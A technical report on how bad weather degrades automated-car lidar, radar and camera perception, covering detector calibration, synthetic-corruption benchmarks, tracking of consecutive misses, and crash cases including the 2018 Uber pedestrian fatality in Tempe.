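| 69 m | 13% | 1.6% | Stopping distance from 100 km/h |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% | Meteorological optical range |

A car travelling at 50 km/h that detects an obstacle 50 metres away stops 29 metres short of it. At 100 km/h, it would hit the obstacle at about 59 km/h.

Whether 5% of the signal is enough depends on how strong the signal was to begin with. Smith and colleagues present results for a lidar that can detect a surface reflecting only 10% of the light at 220 metres in clear air. According to the formula, the same surface returns an equally strong signal at about 50 metres in this fog. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it ignores false echoes from the fog. With a detection range of 50 metres, the car can stop in time from at most about 83 km/h, or 72 km/h if a wet road reduces its braking from 7 to 5 m/s².

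Cameras have a similar problem with low-contrast objects. A person needs roughly 5% contrast to recognise an object. A black object against the horizon keeps that much out to the full 100 metres, but a grey coat with 30% contrast close up falls to 5% at about 60 metres.

*Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) describes experiments in which a car with two roof-mounted lidars drove towards a stationary car on a closed track in heavy fog. The detection software first found the stationary car when it was 27 to 47 metres away. With 27 metres' warning, a car doing 50 km/h could have stopped with 6 metres to spare.

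On one day at the track, the official visibility was 20 to 35 metres. A lidar may therefore detect a car that a person could barely see or not see at all, so visibility and lidar range are different quantities. The definition of visibility also varies. Lee calculates it as 3.912/β and cites a 5% contrast threshold, but 3.912 corresponds to a 2% threshold. For the same fog, Lee's formula gives a visibility about 30% greater than the WMO's definition does. Basing a speed limit on one definition and using a visibility sensor based on the other would be an avoidable insufficiency of specification.

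### Radar: mirrors and wet covers

Fog itself hardly affects radar. A 77 GHz car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets are about 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres across. Waves that much longer than the droplets pass through fog with little loss. *FogDrive* therefore leaves its radar data unchanged, because adding simulated fog would create an error that doesn't occur in reality.

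Smith and colleagues nevertheless recorded a steady fall in the radar signal during a foggy night and morning in March 2022, while visibility stayed about equally poor. They attribute the fall to water collecting on the sensor and the targets. Both works can be right, because fog has little effect on radar waves in the air but can wet the cover they pass through.

A thin layer of ice on a radar's cover reflects and scatters the signal, according to *Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety*. A heater can melt the ice, but a fast heater needs a lot of metal, and ordinary metal heaters block radar.

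Because radar has a long wavelength, many surfaces that are rough to light are smooth to radar and act like mirrors in any weather, as *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024) explains. Vertical walls easily lead to false detections. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) studies signals that bounce three times, in a typical case off a wall, then a cyclist, then the wall again.

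The radar calculates a position from the direction and travel time of the echo, as if the signal had travelled in a straight line. Suppose a wall runs along the road 4 metres to the right and a cyclist is 20 metres straight ahead. Signals that reflect off the wall on their way to and from the cyclist make the radar detect a second cyclist 21.5 metres away, 4 metres behind the wall. This "ghost" moves when the real cyclist moves, so a filter that ignores stationary objects won't remove it. A ghost behind a wall may do no harm, but on a bend, one behind a guard rail can appear in the car's own lane further ahead.

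The same bounces can help the radar detect a cyclist hidden behind a parked van, before there is a direct line of sight. But without a direct echo to compare with the reflected one, it is harder to tell whether the detection is real.

### What rain, spray and snow do

Raindrops are much larger than fog droplets, and heavy rain weakens radar. During a downpour with some hail in October 2022, the radar echo from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its original power. Radar echoes from small objects weaken with the fourth power of distance, so the loss was equivalent to moving the target about three times as far away. Over the whole day, the signal fell by about 0.16 decibels for each additional millimetre of rain per hour. The target was a purpose-made reflector, and a pedestrian reflects radar much more weakly.

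The lidar detected less light reflected from its target during the downpour, but the number of points on the target rose, probably because the wet surface scattered light differently. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a literature review, cites experiments in which rain of 45 mm per hour cut the distance at which a lidar recognised objects by about 30% and the number of valid points by 45%. These results don't necessarily conflict, since Smith and colleagues counted the points on a single bright target. But they show that a high number of points doesn't prove that a lidar is working well.

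Lidar signal loss in rain depends on the size of the drops as well as the rain rate. *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* compared a simulated lidar with a real one. The simulated signal loss was off by 16% on average when the simulated drops had the same sizes as the real ones, and by 32% when their sizes followed a standard textbook distribution. The rain rate is also hard to measure. Smith and colleagues used five drop-measuring instruments on one small site, and the rain rate was still uncertain by about 20 mm per hour in the heaviest rain. A rule that switches off a driving function at 50 mm per hour is therefore hard to apply exactly.

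Spray from other vehicles adds false objects close to the car. For *Data Augmentation of Automotive LIDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Situations*, researchers recorded about 13,000 lidar frames on a wet motorway at around 89 km/h, while another vehicle threw up spray in the next lane. Single drops reflect too little to register, so the false points come from dense clusters of drops, which trail behind the other vehicle and move with it. Fixed test sites such as the British one can't reproduce this moving spray.

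Snowflakes create false points in lidar data, hide objects and weaken the signal, according to *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026). It cites an earlier study in which lidar software detected up to 50% fewer vehicles in heavy snow. That study pooled recordings from several datasets with different lidars, so differences between the sensors may explain some of the loss. Most simulations model only the falling flakes and leave out the snow that settles on cars and kerbs and changes their shape.

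Smith and colleagues' paper presents results from days with overcast skies, rain and fog, but has no comparable figures for glare. They did find that their camera overexposed the white parts of its target as daylight changed after a foggy night, and that its sharpness readings then became unstable. This shows saturation on a test chart, but doesn't measure how often low sun hides a pedestrian.

### A taxonomy of sensor faults

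A wet cover and a weak amplifier can both make a radar's echoes fainter, so engineers who see only the faint echoes can't tell which standard applies. Possenti and colleagues therefore sort faults, a term they use for both problems, by original cause into five categories that apply to all three sensor types.

| Category | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, cracked lens | Ageing laser | Weak receiver amplifier | ISO 26262 |
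| Environmental | Glare, fog, drops on the lens | Fog, dirty window, other lidars' pulses | Water on the cover, ghost objects | ISO 21448 |
| Calibration | Wrong focal length or angle | Error in measured distance | Beam points the wrong way | Mainly ISO 26262 |
| Software inside the sensor | Failed noise reduction | Lost data packets | Failed suppression of interference | ISO 26262 |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens with condensation | Unsteady scanner in fog | Heat-warped housing with ghost objects | Both |

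Synergistic faults can be hard to find. When a cracked camera lens lets in moisture, the condensation comes and goes, so the distortion changes from day to day. A workshop that inspects the camera on a dry afternoon might see only a small crack. A lidar with an unsteady scanner may work acceptably in clear air but in fog develop shifting blind spots that look much like normal variation in the scene.

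These combinations are plausible, but Possenti and colleagues derived them from single faults in the other categories and did not observe them in damaged sensors. They also published software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars). Its severity levels run from mild to extreme but do not correspond to measurements of real damage. Developers can use it to find which faults disrupt their software, but not to estimate how likely those faults are on the road.

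### When several sensors fail together

Developers fit different types of sensor partly in the hope that they won't all fail at once. This works well when a condition affects only one type. Cameras struggle in darkness, but lidar and radar still work because they emit their own signals. Direct sun can saturate a camera while a radar still measures distances correctly. A guard rail can make a radar detect a ghost object where neither a camera nor a lidar detects anything.

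Other conditions affect several sensors at once. Fog reduces the contrast of the camera's image and weakens the lidar's echoes, so the two sensors are poor backups for each other in fog. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of sensor architectures, notes that rain puts drops on lenses, creates spray and reflections on the road, causes false lidar echoes and changes the radar's background noise. Mud and ice can cover every sensor on the front of the car. In the British test, all three sensor types took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped, probably because they and their targets were still wet.

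Heavy rain can make a camera and a radar miss the same pedestrian much more often than their average miss rates would suggest. Suppose, hypothetically, that the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 100. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. Now suppose that 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, where the camera misses 5% of pedestrians and the radar 40%, and that both do better in other weather, so their overall averages stay the same. If the misses are independent within each type of weather, both sensors miss the same pedestrian about once in 5,000 encounters, or 20 times as often, and nearly all of these cases happen in the rain.

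The radar is still well worth having in this example, since the camera alone would miss five times as many pedestrians. But multiplying the two averages and using the result in a safety argument would be a mistake. Developers need to know the miss rates for each condition and how often each condition occurs where the car drives.

Possenti and colleagues point out that late data or a sensor that has shifted in its mounting can disrupt sensor fusion, as weather can. Each sensor then appears to work properly on its own, but their measurements no longer agree. A pedestrian could show up in two places, or the software might reject a correct detection because no other sensor confirms it.

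### Cameras alone or several sensor types

How independently sensors fail is also central to a long dispute over which ones automated cars need. Tesla began dropping radar from its new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras, whereas Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar.

The case for using only cameras starts from the fact that roads are designed for human vision. Signs, lane markings, brake lights and traffic lights all convey information by visible light, and neither radar nor ordinary lidar can detect whether a traffic light is red. A car therefore needs good camera images to drive in traffic, whatever other sensors it has. People also drive almost entirely by sight, which shows that visible light contains enough information for the task, at least when a human brain interprets it.

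Cameras are also cheap, light and detailed. A maker can put them on every car it sells and collect images from far more roads than a small fleet with expensive sensors could cover. Every additional type of sensor has to stay aligned and synchronised with the others, and the software needs a rule for handling conflicting readings. If the radar detects an apparent obstacle under a bridge where the camera shows an empty road, the car may brake for nothing if it follows the radar, but it gains little from having radar if it ignores the reading. Supporters of camera-only systems can argue that when fog makes the images useless, the car should slow down or stop, as a careful human would.

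Supporters of combining several sensor types reply that eyes are a poor benchmark, because people crash in fog and glare too. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, but a camera system must infer it from images. Lidar can detect a solid object on the road even if that kind of object is new to the software. Having several cameras helps when a drop of water covers one, but they all depend on the same light, so low sun or fog can affect every camera facing it. In ISO's terms, adding a sensor that works on a different physical principle can turn a single-point insufficiency into a multiple-point one.

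Disagreement between sensors makes fusion harder, but it also warns that at least one of them may be wrong. A car that has only cameras must judge from the images alone whether they are good enough. This is hard when fog hides a pedestrian, because the image can look much like one of an empty road. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's driver assistance after crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust, a case relevant to how cars detect their own limits.

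Crash rates can't easily settle whether camera-only cars are as safe as cars with several sensor types, because the fleets also differ in software, roads, speeds and whether a person supervises. Using several sensor types has a physical advantage when a driverless car has to keep going at speed in the dark, against low sun or in moderate fog. The advantage is much smaller in conditions that affect every sensor at once, such as very heavy rain or a front end covered in ice. A camera-only car could be acceptably safe within a narrower operational design domain if it reliably detected poor images and slowed down in time. This would require evidence from its developers that it detects poor images, and owners who accept that it stops more often.

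## How altered sensor data become wrong detections

Perception software turns sensor measurements into a list of objects, each with a class, position, size and speed, and passes the list to the planner. Fog or spray becomes dangerous when it changes this list. The list may then omit a real object, include one that doesn't exist, or contain the wrong position, speed or class for an object.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, groups these errors by their effect on the car. If the software misses a stopped truck or places it too far away, the road looks safer than it is and the car may not brake. The car may brake unnecessarily if the software detects a truck that isn't there or places a distant one too close.

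### Inside a learned detector

Most modern object detectors are neural networks. A camera detector passes the image through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to combinations of these, such as legs or wheels. The last layers output many candidate boxes, each with coordinates and a score between 0 and 1 for every class. The software then deletes boxes that score below a confidence threshold. Where several boxes overlap heavily, most designs assume they show the same object and keep only the one with the highest score.

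Bad weather can cause errors at each of these steps. Fog weakens edges, so a pedestrian's score might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. If the threshold is 0.5, the software deletes the box, and the planner receives the same list as it would for an empty road. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that such a miss leaves no trace while the car is driving. Blur can make the boxes around two people walking side by side overlap so much that the software deletes one of the boxes. A reflection on a wet road can look enough like a car for the software to put a box around it.

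Very small changes in sensor data can cause position errors. Suppose the software estimates distance from apparent height, and a person 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels tall in the image at 40 metres. If spray hides the person's feet and shortens the bounding box by 10%, the software estimates the distance as about 44 metres.

Lidar detectors work in a similar way on clouds of points. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested groups of four such networks on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. On nuScenes, 33% of car detections were wrong in clear daylight and 42% were wrong in rain. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not explain the whole increase. Distance had a larger effect. On KITTI, 34% of detections closer than about 35 metres were wrong, compared with 76% of those further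 away, where fewer laser points hit each object. These figures include uncertain detections that the software would later reject.

### Distribution shift

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its average error on the training examples is small. This average is a good estimate of the network's error on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution, meaning a similar mix of weather, lighting, places, cameras and objects. When they don't, the change is called distribution shift.

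In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 real images taken in clear daytime conditions, from the dataset BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on real images from ACDC, a dataset recorded in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

Their results use precision, the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the object classes. A box counts as correct here if it has the right class and its overlap with the labelled box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

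The table shows how far each score fell below its value for clear days. The ranges cover all five detectors.

| Condition | Test images | Fall in mAP | Fall in AP for cars | Fall in AP for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 0–11% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 6–15% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 0–0.5% | 1–11% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 22–34% | 35–49% |

The mAP figure for night looks worst, but it is less reliable than the falls for cars and people, which are based on far more objects. It gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, and the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. The small effect of fog is also doubtful. One detector, Faster R-CNN, reached an AP of 0.61 for trucks in fog but only 0.48 on clear days. Fog can't make trucks easier to recognise, so differences between the two datasets, such as their cameras and locations, must also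 have affected the results.

YOLOv8m, a widely used fast detector, found far fewer people at night than on clear days, but its detections were just as reliable. Its recall for people fell from 54% to 32%, while its precision rose from 74% to 78%.

### Why confidence can stay high

A typical network calculates its score from a number z, which the last layer produces:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A z of 3 gives a score of 0.95. Every training example either is a pedestrian or isn't, so training pushes scores toward 1 or 0. The formula doesn't measure how similar the input is to the training images, so a snow-covered bin that produces a large z gets a high score even if the network has never been trained on snow. A score of 0.02 for a real pedestrian in fog is a confident error in the other direction.

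A detector is calibrated if its scores match its actual success rate. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection under changed conditions, gives the example that detections with a score of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by sorting detections into groups with similar scores:

Calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (share of detections in the group) × |average score − precision|

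Suppose 60 of 100 detections have an average score of 0.9 and 70% of them are correct, while the other 40 have an average score of 0.6 and 55% are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14%.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) was an early large comparison of how calibration holds up under distribution shift in classification tasks. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) tested 3D object detectors. Adding simulated weather and sensor problems to nuScenes data raised the calibration error from 8.6% to 13.0% for a camera detector and from 15.5% to 22.5% for a lidar detector.

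Developers can correct scores after training. The simplest method divides z by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the score of 0.95 becomes 0.82. Developers choose the temperature using labelled data, which normally come from ordinary conditions, and this limits how well the correction works in other conditions. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted a more flexible correction separately for each class. It cut the camera detector's error to 3.0% on normal data. On the altered data the error was 7.4%, which is still much lower than without correction. Their own method also takes into account how closely a detection resembles the training data, but it lowered the error on the altered data only to 7.2%. It helped more when they fitted the detector and the correction in Boston and tested them in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

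The calculation of calibration error includes only the boxes a detector produces, so a well-calibrated detector can still miss objects. A detector that finds one pedestrian with a score of 1 and misses nine others is perfectly calibrated. This may explain why YOLOv8m had a calibration error of 2.0% on clear days and only 1.4% at night, even though Mahin and colleagues found that it missed two-thirds of the people at night. A low calibration error helps a planner decide how far to trust a box, but not whether the detector has missed someone.

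### Fusion and the rule about stationary objects

Some systems produce a separate object list for each sensor and combine the lists with hand-written rules. Others feed data from all the sensors into one network, which learns how to combine them. Late data can disrupt either approach. If a car closes on an object at 30 metres per second, a camera image that arrives a tenth of a second late puts the object 3 metres from where the radar does.

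A well-known rule in driver assistance is to discard radar returns from stationary objects. The measured closing speed of a stationary object straight ahead equals the car's own speed, so the software can identify it easily. Stationary objects on a motorway include bridges, overhead signs and metal covers in the road. Many car radars measure height poorly and can't distinguish a bridge from a truck stopped underneath it. The rule keeps the car from braking for every such return, which would endanger the traffic behind it.

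The rule also discards the truck. At 30 metres per second, a car needs about 79 metres to stop, assuming the half-second reaction time and braking of 7 m/s² used earlier. The radar may pick up the truck at twice that distance, but the rule removes it from the list, so the car must rely on the camera to detect it. In ISO's terms, the rule turns a multiple-point insufficiency back into a single-point one for the objects the car most needs to stop for.

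The rule can also affect moving objects. A pedestrian crossing the road straight ahead moves sideways, so the closing speed is almost the same as for a lamp post. The same applies to a trailer crossing a highway, as in the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. The geometry alone doesn't show that such a rule contributed to the crash.

Developers can relax the rule by keeping any object that the radar has previously measured as moving, so the car still reacts when a vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill. But if the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals another that stopped long before, the software discards the second vehicle because the radar never measured it moving. Developers can also keep stationary returns that the camera confirms. This reduces false braking, but the software still discards a real obstacle if the camera misses it. A radar that measures height well addresses the cause more directly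 because it can distinguish most bridges from most trucks.

### Benchmarks with synthetic corruptions

Recording and labelling enough bad-weather data is slow and expensive, so researchers often simulate it. They take a labelled dataset, alter the images or lidar points, keep the labels, and compare a detector's results before and after. Hendrycks and Dietterich established the approach for ordinary photographs in 2019 with effects such as noise, blur, snow and fog. An early driving version, KITTI-C, has 27 types of corruption for cameras and lidars at five levels of severity, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025).

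Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, focused on detectors that fuse camera and lidar data. Their benchmark applies 16 corruptions at three severities to nuScenes. Fog, for example, has a visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres, and other corruptions remove camera images, drop lidar beams or misalign the sensors. For each corruption, the resilience score is

RS = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / (3 × A_clean)

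where A₁ to A₃ are the detector's scores at the three severities and A_clean is its score on unaltered data. The underlying score combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. A resilience score of 60% means that the detector kept 60% of its normal score on average.

The six detectors in the test kept between 55% and 67% of their clean-data scores when the data were corrupted. Is-Fusion had the highest clean score, 74.0, but kept 62% of it, averaging about 46 on corrupted data. CMT scored 72.9 on clean data and kept 67%, averaging about 49. Choosing by clean score alone would therefore have favored Is-Fusion, even though CMT performed better on corrupted data.

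Averaging over severities also hides sudden changes. The detectors scored about the same in fog with visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, but their scores dropped sharply at 50 metres. A developer needs to know where the drop begins, because an operational design domain could exclude the densest fog. The averages give 50-metre fog the same weight as 300-metre fog, regardless of how often each occurs where the car drives.

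Simulated weather is only useful if it affects detectors in the same way as real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared the two for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They tested many networks on synthetic corruptions and on the real images in ACDC, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.

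| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks overall, but they warn about individual conditions. Their overall conclusion seems too generous for safety work. A correlation of 0.35 means that scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog, and scores on pictures of frost predicted the real-fog scores better. Even a high correlation only shows that the same networks tend to do well in both tests, not how often any of them would miss a pedestrian in real snow. Synthetic benchmarks are therefore useful for finding weaknesses and comparing designs, but they are a poor source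 of error rates. Simulations that model the physics of fog more closely may do better than the simple image effects in this test.

### Tracking and the importance of persistence

A tracker connects detections over time. In each frame, it predicts where every known object should be, matches new detections to these predictions and updates each object's position and speed. If a detection is missing, the tracker can keep predicting the object's position for a while. This is useful because, as *Failing to Learn* (2017) observed, detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even if it barely moves.

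Trackers introduce errors of their own. Many require several detections to confirm a new object, which filters out brief false detections but delays the reaction to a real pedestrian. They also calculate speed from changes in position, so if an object's box jumps by 1 metre between frames a tenth of a second apart, its apparent speed changes by 10 metres per second. Smoothing reduces such jumps but also makes the tracker slower to detect that a car ahead has braked.

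Missed detections are most dangerous when many occur in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case where a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses then lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, these 14 misses would take 1.4 seconds.

How often a detector misses an object in many consecutive frames depends on whether its misses cluster. If it misses an object in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector either always or never finds a given object, the probability is 10%, which is a billion times higher.

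Real detectors fall between the extremes of independent misses and misses that always persist. A simple model keeps the overall miss rate at 10% and uses q for the probability that a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next. The probability that k given consecutive frames are all misses is then 0.1 × q^(k−1).

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Ten in a row | Fourteen in a row |
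|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 0.00000001% | 0.000000000001% |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 100% (fully correlated) | No end | 10% | 10% |

Misses are likely to cluster because successive frames show the same dark coat in the same fog from nearly the same angle, and the same network processes each frame. If the network gives the coat a low score once, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. Even if q is only 50%, ten consecutive misses are about two million times as likely as they would be if the misses were independent.

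*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested how missed detections affect collisions in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Fewer runs ended in a collision when the software detected the vehicle in more frames, but increasing detection beyond about 75% of frames made no further difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much stronger effect on collisions.

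When averaged over frames, recall is the same 90% for a detector that misses every pedestrian in one frame out of ten and one that never detects one pedestrian in ten. A tracker can make the first detector's errors almost harmless, but the second detector will eventually lead the car to hit someone. Frame averages also usually count distant objects as much as close ones. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a safety argument for perception software, therefore focuses on patterns of errors, such as repeated misses within 20 metres of the car, and excludes distant errors that don't affect safety. Developers can test for such patterns with Possenti and colleagues' software, which can apply a sensor fault to consecutive frames.

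Clustering also reduces how much a dataset can prove, because thousands of frames may contain only a dozen separate encounters with rain. Patel and Jung ran 240 statistical tests of whether their lidar detectors kept wrong detections below a limit after a change of distance, weather or dataset. When they counted every frame as independent evidence, 168 tests were conclusive, but only 5 were when they counted each recorded drive or scene once.

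### What the remedies gain and cost

The most obvious remedy is to train detectors on images of bad weather. Synthetic fog needs no new labelling because the labels from the clear images still apply. In a 2018 experiment that Taylor and colleagues summarise, further training on synthetic fog raised the average precision (AP) for cars from 30.5 to 35.3, but the test contained only 33 real images. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that synthetic fog alone was not enough. Training on synthetic fog before real fog raised mean AP by at most 0.0117, or about 1.2 points out of 100, compared with training on real fog only. A training set with mixed fog densities worked about as well as one a third larger with a single density. Synthetic fog therefore seems more useful for supplementing real recordings than for replacing them.

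Gains on lidar data are also moderate. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its method raised the AP for cars on corrupted KITTI data from 61.0 to 64.4 for one detector and from 62.2 to 67.1 for another. On a second dataset, one detector's AP for pedestrians fell from 4.2 to 3.9. That detector was already close to useless for pedestrians, but the drop is still a reason for developers to check each class separately after retraining.

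Domain adaptation uses unlabeled images from the new conditions. Some methods train the network to produce similar internal features for clear and foggy images. In the studies that Taylor and colleagues list, one such method raised mAP in synthetic fog from 18.8 to 27.6. A later one raised it from 23.4 to 42.3, close to the 45.6 of a detector trained on fully labeled foggy images. These gains are large, but they were measured in simulated fog, and each new condition requires retraining and retesting.

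Other adaptation methods use the detector's own confident detections as labels for further training. This works badly if distribution shift has made the confidence scores unreliable. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* explains that confident false detections then become training labels, while the method discards correct detections with low scores. The detector can therefore learn to repeat its mistakes.

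Developers can also lower the detector's confidence threshold without changing the network. Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold meant to limit misses to 20% of objects. When they set it on clear days, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back to 20% but produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image. No planner could brake for that many objects, so other software would have to remove most of them and might also remove real pedestrians.

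One proposal is to make the trade-off between false detections and misses explicit. Let λ be the number of false detections a developer would accept to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a box shows a real object. Keeping the box has an expected loss of 1 − p, and deleting it has an expected loss of λp. The software should therefore keep the box if p ≥ 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, it keeps every box that is at least 10% likely to be real. The rule is sound but needs calibrated probabilities, which are hardest to obtain in unfamiliar weather.

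Results for fused sensors look more impressive, partly because of how researchers test them. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined lidar with a large, general-purpose image network. In simulated fog and snow, their system reached an AP for cars of 86.7, compared with 62.6 for an earlier fusion detector. However, they had prepared the image network using the same types of corruption that appear in the benchmark. This is a sensible way to train for known conditions, but it gives little evidence about unforeseen ones. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the network trains only on clean data and is then evaluated on corrupted data.

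An extra sensor also helps less if the network relies mainly on another one. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, removing up to five of the six camera images had little effect on the fusion detectors, while removing up to 20 of the lidar's 32 beams had a large effect, so the cameras were evidently not a full backup for the lidar. Losing camera images and lidar data together was much worse than losing either the images or some lidar echoes alone. Fusion can make this combined loss harder to prevent because, as Possenti and colleagues note, it can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. A car may then keep driving normally on its lidar while nobody knows that its cameras have stopped contributing.

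## How a vehicle can perceive a situation and still misunderstand it

A car can correctly detect every object in a scene and still respond wrongly. A school bus at the kerb is an ordinary obstacle until its red lights flash. Drivers then have to stop and stay stopped, because children may walk out in front of the bus. The distances and speeds can be identical before and after the lights start flashing, so the car can't determine whether to stop from those measurements alone.

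### From a list of objects to a decision

Understanding a traffic scene takes at least five steps: identifying the objects, working out how they relate, predicting what they will do, knowing which rule applies, and choosing between rules when they conflict. Driving software rarely has a separate module for each step, and a neural network may do several at once. The division still helps engineers diagnose failures, because each step has gone wrong on public roads.

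Identification is hardest when an object or surface is unfamiliar. In August 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into wet concrete, as the New York Times reported in *Driverless Car Gets Stuck in Wet Concrete in San Francisco* (2023). Wet concrete is flat and grey, so software that judged the ground by its shape alone would treat it as road.

Relations between objects matter because one object can determine how another moves. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the two trucks pointed in different directions. A human driver would see that the tow truck determines where the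 pickup goes.

Prediction can fail even when every object is familiar. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco when its software predicted that an approaching car in a right-turn lane would turn into its path. The Cruise car braked in the middle of the junction. The other car, which was speeding, went straight and hit it. Cruise recalled the software in 80 vehicles. Good prediction also accounts for location, since children are more likely to run into the road near a school. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in January 2026, but that does not establish that the car did anything wrong.

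The fourth step is knowing which rule applies. A police officer's hand signals overrule a traffic light, even if a van briefly hides the officer. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a collision in which one of its cars had followed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Presumably the software stopped treating the directions as valid once it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and over construction zones, the latter described in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), may also involve this step.

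Traffic rules often conflict, for example when a delivery van blocks a lane and the only way past is over a solid line. The software needs a way to rank the rules or weigh them against each other. Waymo's trouble with school buses came partly from how its software resolved such conflicts.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with no past

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's calculations in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

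The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the classification then kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted motion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between following the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
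| 2.5 | Bicycle | Following the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's motion from its past positions and the goals assigned to its class. A typical goal for a vehicle or bicycle was to continue along its lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

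Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It takes at least two positions to calculate a speed, so after each change the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her path correctly, because Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This was a surprising insufficiency of specification, since people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. Either insufficiency could have caused trouble alone, and discarding the motion history made the performance insufficiency much worse.

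The car had plenty of room to stop when its radar first detected her. It was roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, it could have stopped in about 39 metres, so braking two seconds before impact would just have been enough. The software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres away.

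Even then, it did not brake at once, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, to prevent hard braking for false alarms. If braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system was designed only to give a warning and slow the car gradually. Uber expected the operator to intervene, but she had been looking at her phone.

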